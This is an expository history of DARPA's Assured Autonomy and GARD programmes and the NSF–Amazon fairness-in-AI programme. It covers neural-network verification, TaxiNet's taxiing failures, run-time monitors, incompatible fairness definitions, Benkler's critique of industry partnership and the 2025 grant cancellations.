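Machine-learning software is hard to certify even when it stops learning before deployment. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires evidence that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. Engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and check that their tests have exercised all of it. Cofer (2023) explains in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that neither check is much use for a neural network. No single weight in the network corresponds to a requirement, and a few tests can exercise all the code without revealing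 unintended behaviour. Darren Cofer works at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company that had a team in the programme.

A manufacturer could instead drive or fly the system until it had a convincing accident record. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that an automated car is no worse, its maker would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, because a car as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of going that far without one. *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation to prospective applicants (Neema, 2017), quoted the RAND Corporation's estimate that showing the car is 20% better would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA (2017) thought it offered very little confidence about rare, disastrous events.

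DARPA defined a *learning-enabled component* as one whose behaviour depends on knowledge it acquires and updates through a learning process. Examples include a network that reads camera images and a controller that learned to steer by trial and error. The NSF later used "learning-enabled" in a solicitation. In *continual assurance*, engineers gather provisional evidence at design time that the system is safe and works correctly, then monitor and update that evidence in operation as the system and its surroundings change. For example, they might show that a car stops in time on dry roads, then have it check for ice while driving.

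### Teams and targets

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Teams in the first built tools for design and verification, and those in the second built monitors and safer learning algorithms. Teams in the third worked on assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a claim about safety. Teams in the fourth supplied the vehicles and set the problems, and could not also work in the other three areas.

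Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army ground vehicle centre led the evaluation. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. In *Assured Learning*, the software company Galois lists Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin as its research partners. Oregon State, Berkeley and SRI had also joined Explainable AI.

Neema's presentation included these targets:

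| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the system that the methods can handle | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Computing overhead of monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, as a multiple of current practice | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Neema put current practice at 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, so the last target amounts to 10 to 100 trials. He labelled the figures as illustrations and asked applicants to propose their own measures. The figures still show that DARPA saw progress as handling a harder problem with less testing in each phase.

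### What a proof has to show

The first step is to write a safety property precisely enough for a computer to check. Boeing wanted an aircraft to taxi along a runway without straying more than 1.5 metres from the centreline. If c is the distance from the centreline, the property is:

□(|c| ≤ 1.5)

The symbol □ means "at every moment".

To verify the property at design time, engineers work out every state that the vehicle could reach. A state is the set of numbers that describes the vehicle at one moment, such as its position and heading. Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states and W the set of disturbances the engineers allow for, such as gusts of wind. N(x, w) is the learned component's output in state x under disturbance w, and f gives the next state. The reachable sets are:

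R₀ = X₀

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, N(x, w), w) : x ∈ Rₜ, w ∈ W }

If U is the set of unsafe states, the vehicle is safe up to time T when:

Rₜ ∩ U = ∅ for every t from 0 to T

In other words, no reachable state is unsafe. A computer can rarely calculate Rₜ exactly, so it calculates a larger set guaranteed to contain Rₜ. If the larger set does not overlap U, the vehicle is safe. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may never reach the states they share.

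Consider a much simplified aircraft that is x metres from the centreline. A network estimates x with an error e, and at each step the controller removes half of the estimated distance:

x_next = x − ½(x + e) = ½x − ½e

If the aircraft starts within 1 metre of the line and the error never exceeds 0.4 metres, it will be within 0.7 metres after one step and 0.55 after two. The bound keeps falling towards 0.4, so the aircraft stays within the 1.5-metre limit. If the error can reach 2 metres, the bound rises to 1.5, then 1.75, which is over the limit, so the proof fails. The largest error the aircraft can tolerate is 1.5 metres.

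This turns a question about the aircraft into one about whether the network's error is below 1.5 metres for every image the camera could produce. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar approach to Boeing's aircraft, separating the network from the controller and the aircraft's motion.

Answering the question requires finding limits on the network's output. Many artificial neurons pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose a network's input z lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes max(0, z), another computes max(0, −z), and the network adds the results. The output is the absolute value of z, which is at most 1. But a program that considers each neuron separately will calculate a maximum of 1 for each and add them to get an upper limit of 2.

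The program can correct this by treating positive and negative z as separate cases. But splitting n neurons may produce 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons. Good tools rule out most cases without examining each one, but this growth is a major reason large networks are hard to verify.

A proof also stops applying if its assumptions become false in operation, for instance if the error in the example rises above 0.4 metres. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies monitors for such assumptions. One of its cases, based on a problem from the DARPA programme, is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and inspects it for cracks. The vehicle's steering network receives only the pipe's direction and distance, which makes it much easier to analyse than a network that processes images.

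### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

Boeing's experimental system, TaxiNet, used a camera on the aircraft's wing. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller used the estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a version with more than two million parameters. Each input image was 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 216,000 numbers. Nobody can write a formula that specifies which combinations of those numbers are possible views of a runway.

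A team from Berkeley and Boeing began by looking for cases where a neural network for aircraft taxiing failed, a technique called *falsification*. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), they used the VerifAI toolkit to vary the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and direction, and ran each case for 30 seconds in a flight simulator. Boeing did not initially tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they could not guess its weaknesses from gaps in the data.

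The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so the researchers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay within that distance. In more than 4,000 random runs, it succeeded 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

The researchers then looked for causes. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crossed it and hid the markings. It was also unreliable on clear afternoons. The aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and the problem disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the true position and heading, it succeeded in every case that had failed before, which showed that the network had caused all the failures.

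Retraining the network on new images from the simulator helped:

| Version of the network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on more evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the intersection than the two before it, but worse along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers trained the second version further on extra images of the intersection, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Training a network on more examples of a failure does not necessarily make the whole system safer.

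Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype. Many of the simulated runs began badly off course, so the figure does not predict how often the system would fail on a real runway. Even if the aircraft had succeeded in all 4,000 runs, the researchers could have been 95% confident only that it failed in fewer than about 1 in 1,300 cases, and only under the conditions the simulator could produce.

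### Monitoring and stopping

Collins Aerospace worked on keeping the aircraft safe when its network failed. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimated the aircraft's position without the network. One used GPS, one used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and one used acceleration measurements. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data.

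A selector chose the monitor with the most reliable estimate, and a simple program then told the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, so the aircraft did not have to stop on the runway after every doubtful reading. Collins generated the selector and the program from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. To test the design, the company used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

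As in Platzer's project for the Future of Life Institute, safety did not depend on understanding the learned component. But taxiing is a favourable case, because GPS can check an aircraft's position and an aircraft on the ground can stop. Cofer asked whether engineers could always build monitors and fallbacks that were easier to verify than the network itself. A monitor for a network that recognises pedestrians, for example, might have to recognise pedestrians too.

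The assurance case used this evidence to support its main claim, that the network would not cause the aircraft to break its safety requirements. The supporting claims were that the monitors were diverse, that the selector and stopping program were correct, and that the aircraft would respond suitably to a problem. Reviewers could examine each claim and see what would follow if its evidence proved wrong.

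Asaadi and colleagues expressed part of the argument as a probability that the aircraft could calculate as it moved. Their model estimated how likely the aircraft was to be within 2 metres of the centreline, a limit based on interviews with pilots, and forecast its position about 2 seconds ahead. If the probability of exceeding the limit reached 30%, the system treated the safety claim as false. The model's output determined whether the aircraft continued, slowed or stopped.

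The engineers chose 30% as a compromise between leaving the runway and stopping too often. A threshold of p makes sense if a missed violation is (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as an unnecessary stop, which is only 2.3 times as bad at 30%. That ratio may be reasonable for drifting just over a 2-metre line but would be far too low for leaving the runway.

In one simulated test, a network trained in clear weather had to work under cloud. It detected only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the 2-metre limit. The assurance model detected 99%, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of safe cases. Asaadi and colleagues were "cautiously optimistic" and said that their tests were not exhaustive. They recommended updating the written argument only between missions, because its main purpose is to convince people.

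### The first-phase results

In January 2020, DARPA announced the results of the programme's first 18 months. In a live exercise with a small Boeing test aircraft, the assurance software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered the aircraft around it. It also detected when researchers blocked or distorted the camera's view, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

The Army's ground vehicle centre tested software from the research company HRL Laboratories on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. The vehicle measured distances with laser light (lidar), and a learned component sorted the measurements into ground and everything else so that the vehicle could avoid obstacles. HRL proved that the method had certain correctness properties, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical model used in the proofs.

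Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. The vehicle did in one mission what would typically have taken several, which saved significant time and energy. This is mainly evidence that machine learning was useful, since a vehicle can finish faster without becoming safer.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives no failure rates for the three demonstrations. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The second phase would cover more hazards, larger problems and greater changes in the environment.

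### Collision avoidance in flight

Boeing next worked on keeping two aircraft apart in the air, where they cannot stop. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network that learned to avoid another aircraft in a simplified simulation, over the equivalent of three years of flying. The network received eight numbers, such as the two aircraft's speeds and the distance between them, and had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, with fewer than 70,000 parameters in total. The system produced a list of waypoints rather than direct commands to the engine and rudder, so engineers or other software could check the route before the aircraft flew it.

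In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the system kept a safe distance and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together. The researchers assumed that the other aircraft would hold its course and that the system knew both aircraft's positions perfectly. They judged the 2% failure rate too high for the network to operate without a separate safety monitor. In 2021 they demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane, near Moses Lake in Washington State.

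Collins supplied the monitor, which predicted where the network's route and a backup planner's route would take the aircraft and chose between them. The network was small enough to analyse formally with a verification tool called Marabou. Cofer reports that when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away. Marabou also showed that the network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance. Testing would have found this fault only if someone had happened to try the right conditions.

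Boeing had finished training both networks before the aircraft used them. The demonstrations therefore covered trained systems in a changing environment, but not systems that kept learning in service, which had been part of DARPA's original case for the programme.

### What entered later practice

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists the programme's output as a public toolbox, a community of researchers, safety workshops and a competition for verifying neural networks. Its abstract gives no results against the programme's 2017 targets. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credit the programme with advances in formal methods and monitoring, but they found no framework for judging how thorough the many new assurance techniques were or which worked best.

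The programme's clearest route into regulation was through Collins Aerospace. In April 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, a joint study of how mathematical verification could support the certification of machine learning. The study uses the example of a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last, and concludes that verification tools need to be able to handle larger problems. American and European industry groups were also drafting a certification standard for machine learning in aircraft.

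Run-time monitors have entered commercial development too. Shield AI (2025), a defence company, reported in December 2025 that it was building a set of monitors for its Hivemind flight software to comply with the standard ASTM F3269-21. DARPA deserves little credit for the standard, since an earlier version appeared in 2017, before the programme's research began, and Cofer cites a 2013 report from the Air Force Research Laboratory alongside it.

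DARPA continued the work under another name. In 2022 it asked for proposals that combined machine learning with symbolic reasoning to make AI "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy". Collins and SRI joined the resulting programme, and SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* gives SRI's share of the funding as $5.4 million.

### GARD and AI Next

A separate programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), dealt with deliberate attacks. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Earlier defences worked against particular known attacks, and DARPA wanted broader ones. According to DARPA (2021), GARD produced a public testbed called Armory and helped develop the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which had begun outside the programme. Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's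 Chief Digital and AI Office. In September 2018 the agency had also announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programmes. Its aims included more capable AI as well as robustness and explainability, so the total does not measure DARPA's spending on safety.

### The limits of verification in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have improved much since 2017. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compared seven tools on up to 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which is sensible because a false proof of safety could be worse than no answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on a network's output and, if those limits are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Its designers reported that a new method cut the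 running time on some problems by more than half.

The 2025 problems included one based on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer rules out every kind of analysis. But many verification questions are local, meaning they concern whether small changes to one image could change the network's answer. A proof about one photograph of a stop sign applies to slightly altered copies, but not to the same sign in the rain or from another angle. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. α,β-CROWN accepts transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, but proving a limited property of a small transformer is very different from proving that a model with billions of parameters is safe in every conversation.

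Some tools include methods that can handle larger networks but give weaker guarantees. One such method, in Vanderbilt's fifth-placed tool, is statistical and gives only a probability that the property holds. That may be enough for an inspection robot, but not for a part whose failure could crash an airliner.

Researchers also still use Boeing's taxiing problem. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "shield", a program that blocks unsafe actions, for an aircraft that must stay within 0.8 metres of the centreline. The calculation covers an unlimited period and allows no risk of the aircraft going beyond that limit. But the shield's rules use the aircraft's heading and distance from the line, so the result leaves out the task of interpreting camera images, which had caused all of TaxiNet's failures.

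Faster tools will not solve the problem of specification. An engineer can easily write "stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline", but nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Cofer pointed out that neural networks are most useful for perception but also hardest to verify there, because the networks are huge and their requirements are difficult to state. In 2023 he thought engineers could make progress on certifying networks whose failure would do little harm and networks with a few simple numerical inputs.

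Cofer suggested describing test conditions as scenarios, such as "overcast, four in the afternoon", instead of as pixels. The Berkeley team had done this with TaxiNet and found realistic failures. But the method can find only failures that the simulator can represent. A simulator without shadows would not have revealed TaxiNet's trouble on clear afternoons. Everyone involved also agreed that the aircraft should stay on the runway, whereas people may disagree about the requirement itself when a system decides who gets a job or a loan.

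## The National Science Foundation's fairness programme with Amazon, 2019 to 2022

In March 2019 the NSF and Amazon announced that they would jointly fund research on fairness in AI. Over three rounds the NSF chose 34 projects, on subjects including hiring, speech recognition and juvenile justice. The researchers often had to begin by choosing between incompatible definitions of fairness.

### Three rounds of awards

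In its first solicitation, 19-571, the NSF (2019) invited proposals on designing fairness into AI systems, detecting and preventing bias, making systems transparent and accountable, and finding out what makes an algorithm trustworthy. It expected to make six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million each, for up to three years, totaling $7.6 million. A computer scientist had to lead each project, and applicants had to explain how they would try their ideas in real systems and measure success. Unlike DARPA, the NSF let researchers choose their own measures and set no targets for successive phases. It also set no special limit on overhead, unlike the Future of Life Institute.

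The NSF announced ten awards in March 2020, according to Wright's (2020) *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI*. If every team received at least the minimum, the round cost at least $7.5 million. The second solicitation, 20-566, had a deadline in July 2020 and led to 11 awards, which the NSF (2021) listed without amounts. The NSF (2021) set a range of $600,000 to $1 million per project for the third, 21-585, citing expected demand and available money. It planned 10 to 12 awards, again for $7.6 million. The NSF (2022) then announced 13 awards worth up to $9.5 million, or about $731,000 each, close to the $692,000 average in Open Philanthropy's deep learning competition the same year.

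The NSF's online award pages leave out Amazon's money, according to the NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so adding them up gives too low a total. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* lists an amount for each of the 13 projects of 2022. These amounts are almost certainly just the NSF's share, since they add up to only $6,255,099 and ten of them are below the $600,000 minimum for a whole project. If so, Amazon paid up to $3.24 million, or about a third of the round.

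In Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*, Henry Kautz, who ran the NSF division in charge, said that NSF and Amazon each originally intended to provide about $10 million over three years. Amazon may have paid a larger share of the first two rounds.

The NSF also changed how it described the problem. In 2019 it wrote mostly about algorithms, data and interfaces. By 2021 it was calling fairness a "socio-technical challenge" and asking for help from sociology and economics. It was also inviting work on *participatory design*, in which the people a system will affect help to design it. The NSF listed the budget range as the only significant change from the second solicitation, so much of the new wording probably dates from 2020.

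### When definitions of fairness conflict

Take a tool that shortlists job applicants from two groups, A and B. Let D = 1 mean that the tool shortlists a person, Y = 1 that the person is qualified, and G the person's group. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to shortlist the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

*Equalised odds* requires the tool to treat equally qualified people alike, whatever their group:

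P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

In other words, the tool must shortlist the same share of qualified people in both groups, and the same share of unqualified people.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' *base rates*. The table compares two invented tools:

| Tool | Group | Qualified people shortlisted | Unqualified people shortlisted | Total shortlisted |
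|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 100 |
| Equalised odds | B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 100 |
| Demographic parity | A | 32 of 50 (64%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 35 of 100 |
| Demographic parity | B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 35 of 100 |

No adjustment to either tool would satisfy both criteria. If p is a group's base rate, t the share of qualified people shortlisted and f the share of unqualified people shortlisted, the tool shortlists this share of the group:

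tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Under equalised odds, t and f are the same for both groups, so the difference between the groups' totals is:

(t − f)(p_A − p_B)

For the first tool, the gap is (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.21, the difference between 45% and 24%. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f. A tool with t equal to f shortlists unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, so it is no better than random selection.

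The choice between the criteria depends partly on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the data come from managers who undervalued people in group B, the true base rates may be equal, and a tool that satisfies equalised odds will reproduce the managers' mistake. If the data are accurate, the second tool turns away 18 qualified people from group A and only one from group B. American hiring guidelines have used a looser form of parity since 1978, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. The first tool would fall well short of that threshold, because its rate for group B is only 53% of its rate for group A.

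A third criterion, *calibration*, requires a given score to mean the same thing for both groups. The first tool fails the yes-or-no version of this test, because 89% of the people it shortlists from group A are qualified but only 67% of those from group B. A dispute over calibration helped make fairness a large research subject. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that when base rates differ, no tool that makes mistakes can meet both standards.

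The NSF was building on a young but active field. In 2019 it cited a 2017 report by the National Academies and the Royal Society, which named fairness among the main social challenges of machine learning, and a 2018 workshop on how to define fairness and what causes unfairness. It also invited more proofs that fairness criteria conflict. In 2021 it added that many of the statistical measures of fairness came from older work on educational testing and hiring.

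Such proofs show which combinations of criteria are impossible, but not which criterion to give up. In 2021 the NSF wrote that this choice, which an assurance engineer would call validation, "goes beyond the technology domain" and should involve policymakers, businesses and the justice system.

### What the researchers proposed

Mark Hasegawa-Johnson of the University of Illinois led a project on speech recognition, which often works less well for people with regional accents, second-language accents or disabilities. Researchers usually measure it by the word error rate:

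(substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

An average error rate can hide serious failures for a small group of users. Suppose a speech recognition system gets 5% of words wrong for 95% of its users and 40% wrong for the rest. If everyone speaks equally often, the average is 6.75%. Reducing the majority's error rate from 5% to 4% would lower the average by 0.95 percentage points, while halving the minority's would lower it by 1 point. A developer who looks only at the average has little reason to prefer the second improvement.

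Hasegawa-Johnson's team wanted to count a speech recogniser as working well only if it worked well for everyone. They planned tests that anyone could run on a finished system, further tests to identify which sounds in a dialect confused it, and a training method to make a system work equally well for every group in the data. They would assign speakers to a group only if the speakers had declared themselves members. This avoids guessing people's backgrounds from their voices, but leaves out those who have never mentioned theirs.

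At the University of Pennsylvania, Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns questioned the usual assumption that fairness reduces accuracy, which comes from treating fairness as a constraint on a single model. Suppose a lender's model misjudges 10% of 900 majority applicants and 30% of 100 minority applicants, or 120 people in all. If the lender equalises the error rates by making the model worse for the majority, the total rises to 300. But if someone finds a model with a 15% error rate for minority applicants, and the lender uses it only for them, the total falls to 105 and neither group's error rate rises.

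In 2022 Kearns and Roth published a method of this kind with Ira Globus-Harris, called "bias bounties". Outsiders look for a group that a model serves badly and submit a better model for that group. If tests confirm the improvement, the system adopts it for members of the group. People can belong to several groups, so a new improvement may undo an older one, and the method checks for this and repairs it. It does not guarantee equal error rates, which are still 10% and 15% in the lending example. A lender also could not lawfully apply a separate model to applicants because of their race.

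Yiling Chen and Ariel Procaccia of Harvard started from people's preferences instead of error rates. They argued that the usual fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect, and planned to study this in systems that help decide where to resettle refugees. One plan might find work for 60% of refugees from one country and 70% of those from another, while a second finds work for 55% of each. The second plan satisfies parity because the employment rates are equal, but it leaves both groups worse off. Chen and Procaccia represented preferences by *utility functions*, which score outcomes by how much a person values them, much like the rewards in Russell's work on value learning.

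Other projects overlapped with DARPA's Explainable AI programme. Researchers at Bowling Green State University planned to generate explanations of the scores that juvenile courts use to predict reoffending, then test whether the explanations helped the real users, young people and officials, to understand the scores. Most participants in DARPA's studies were not real users. The NSF also funded both sides of the dispute over explaining black-box models. In 2021 it made an award for post-hoc explanations, and in 2022 it made one to Cynthia Rudin, a critic of such explanations, for readable models to guide the treatment of patients at risk of seizures.

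The published summary of Rudin's project concerns trust and troubleshooting, not unjustified differences between groups. "Fairness" in this programme was evidently as broad a term as "robust and beneficial" had been in 2015, and could cover much work on making AI understandable.

### Trust and acceptance

The NSF justified the programme in 2019 by arguing that broad acceptance of AI systems depended on their trustworthiness, which in turn depended on being able to show that they were fair, transparent, explainable and accountable. It said the funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems" and help the United States benefit from the technology.

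This reasoning suited systems that already made decisions about the public. A person who loses a job or stays in detention because of a score may have a legal right to know why, and the NSF named non-discrimination and due process among the problems that AI raised. Accountability mattered for the same reason. Wright reports that Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, wanted to know who was responsible when an AI system made an unfair decision. The language also suited both funders, since Congress created the NSF partly to advance national prosperity and Amazon sold AI products.

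But acceptance is a poor measure of fairness, since people may accept an unfair system because they do not know how it works. DARPA's goal of appropriate trust had made more allowance for people to distrust a system. The NSF invited methods for detecting bias in systems already in use, which might well give people reasons to reject those systems. In its summary of the programme, however, it assumed that the research would lead to wider use of AI systems.

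### Benkler's objection

In May 2019 Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, criticised this kind of partnership in *Nature*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes him as writing that companies have useful knowledge but "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society. He wanted public money to go to organisations that work on fair AI, and he wanted those organisations to operate openly and use peer review. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reports that he also wanted governments to make companies share data with independent researchers.

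Amazon had an obvious interest in AI fairness. In January 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that Amazon's face-analysis software misjudged the gender of 31% of the darker-skinned women in their test and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon disputed the test. The Intercept (2019) later listed the NSF programme alongside ethics principles and fairness tools from Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM.

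The NSF replied to Benkler in an email to AIwire. It said Amazon would play no part in choosing the projects, the results would be open, and Amazon's researchers would advise a project only if the awardee consented.

The solicitations support the reply about how proposals were selected. Amazon could not take part in the review, watch it or see the proposals. The NSF would tell Amazon only how many proposals it had received, how many institutions had applied and how many proposals fell into each rating category. Once there were winners, the NSF would give Amazon their names, contact details and NSF budgets so that it could pay them. By 2021 the NSF had also barred people from applying in their capacity as Amazon employees or consultants, though a professor who worked part-time for Amazon could still apply through a university.

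Benkler's point about framing concerns an earlier stage, since somebody has to decide what counts as fairness research before reviewers can rank it. According to the NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, the idea for the programme came out of a conversation between the agency and Amazon. The two asked for computational research that would be tried in real systems. A sociologist who thought that courts should stop using risk scores could join such a project but not lead it without expertise in computer science, and would have struggled to describe an innovation to deploy. The programme could therefore exclude that work without Amazon reading any proposals. But this is not strong evidence that Amazon insisted on the wording, because the NSF's computing directorate might have written much the same solicitation alone.

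The NSF's email also left out some of the rights Amazon had after projects were selected. Amazon paid its share directly, through its own contract or gift. It could require reports in a format it chose, as well as phone calls, meetings and on-site reviews. Amazon staff could not direct the research, and the NSF told awardees not to give the company confidential information. Still, the right to ask for regular reports gave Amazon more contact with the projects than it would have had by advising only when invited.

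The terms on intellectual property favoured companies, especially Amazon. Researchers had to release their code under a permissive licence, which lets a company use it in a product without publishing the product's own code. The NSF normally ruled out licences such as the GPL, which do not allow this. Researchers could patent their inventions but had to give the NSF and Amazon a free worldwide licence to use them. Amazon's competitors could use the published code and papers but had no such right to the patents.

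Neither solicitation required Amazon to share data, although the NSF had cited companies' data as a reason to work with them. In 2019 Amazon could offer researchers software, including prototypes, and computing infrastructure. By 2021 it could only refer them to software that was already public and to other support. This change gave Amazon less opportunity to influence a project, but it also made Amazon less useful as a partner.

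The NSF seems not to have avoided topics related to Amazon's business. A Columbia team studied discrimination in online auctions, pricing and marketing, and a team at the University of Texas at Dallas planned to predict online purchases. But none of the published summaries from 2021 and 2022 describes an audit of a named Amazon product. This may be because researchers did not propose one, or because a company's systems are hard to study without its help.

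Career prospects might also have given Amazon influence over researchers, and rules about selection could not prevent that. The NSF's solicitations pointed applicants to Amazon's research awards, and Kautz told Nextgov that students might find jobs through the company's involvement. A student who hopes to work at Amazon has a reason not to embarrass it, much as Open Philanthropy's grantees had a reason not to embarrass their funder.

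Amazon's planned contribution was about $3.3 million a year. The NSF's annual budget was about $9 billion in 2025, so it could probably have paid for the programme alone, as Benkler wanted. The NSF explained that Amazon also brought expertise, practical problems and a faster way to put research into use. Benkler worried less about the money than about this kind of involvement, which the NSF's rules for choosing projects did not address.

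### After 2022

The third solicitation was the last. The partners had planned three years of funding, and the NSF has since archived the programme's page. Awards lasted up to three years, so most projects from the first two rounds had probably ended by 2025.

In April 2025 the NSF cancelled hundreds of grants to comply with President Trump's orders against research on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that one belonged to a computer scientist studying how AI could reduce bias in medical information. He did not name the project, but the description closely matches Bias Reduction in Medical Information (BRIMI), the University of Connecticut's 2022 award. Its investigators wanted to detect biased or false health information that disproportionately harmed minority groups, so the project involved both of the subjects the NSF was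 abandoning.

The full effect on the programme is hard to establish. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks cancelled research grants, noted in May 2026 that the NSF had not updated its public list of terminations since June 2025. In June 2026, Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026) put the unspent value of terminated NSF grants across all subjects at $762.46 million and reported that a new round of terminations had begun.

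Following the NSF's instructions gave researchers little protection against such a change. In 2021 the agency had strongly encouraged applicants to include plans for bringing under-represented groups into computing. In 2025 it cancelled a bird-feeder study whose leader had made a similar commitment to include disabled people and people of colour. She told O'Brien that she had expected, at worst, to be told to drop that part of the work.

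## Contacts between the two sides, from the NSF letter of 2015 to the joint programme of 2023

The NSF shared the cost of a research programme with Amazon in 2019, but did not do so with Open Philanthropy until 2023. In 2015 an NSF official contacted Stuart Russell, and in 2016 the Future of Life Institute sent a speaker to a workshop with staff from the White House and the intelligence research agency IARPA. Officials and philanthropists had therefore known about each other's work long before 2023, so ignorance cannot explain why they ran separate programmes. Ideas from the philanthropic side appeared in official documents years before they received joint funding.

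### The NSF's letter of August 2015

The NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* of 28 August 2015 invited proposals on AI systems that monitor themselves, eight weeks after the Future of Life Institute announced its grants. The NSF wrote that a truly robust system must recognise its own limits, predict its own breakdown and act appropriately. It wanted systems to stay robust when inputs or commands were wrong, when an adversary manipulated them, and when the system modified itself or met a new situation after deployment.

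The NSF named five topics: measures of uncertainty about performance, self-diagnosis, ways to ensure good behaviour after deployment, self-inspection and self-repair, and changes in behaviour when a system is not working as expected. It argued that ordinary measures such as error rates gave a very incomplete picture of how useful a system would be.

Suppose two image classifiers each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test gives them the same score. The first is equally confident about every answer. The second has low confidence in 20 answers, which include nine of its ten mistakes. Someone who checks those 20 answers will catch nine mistakes, compared with an average of two from checking 20 of the first classifier's answers at random.

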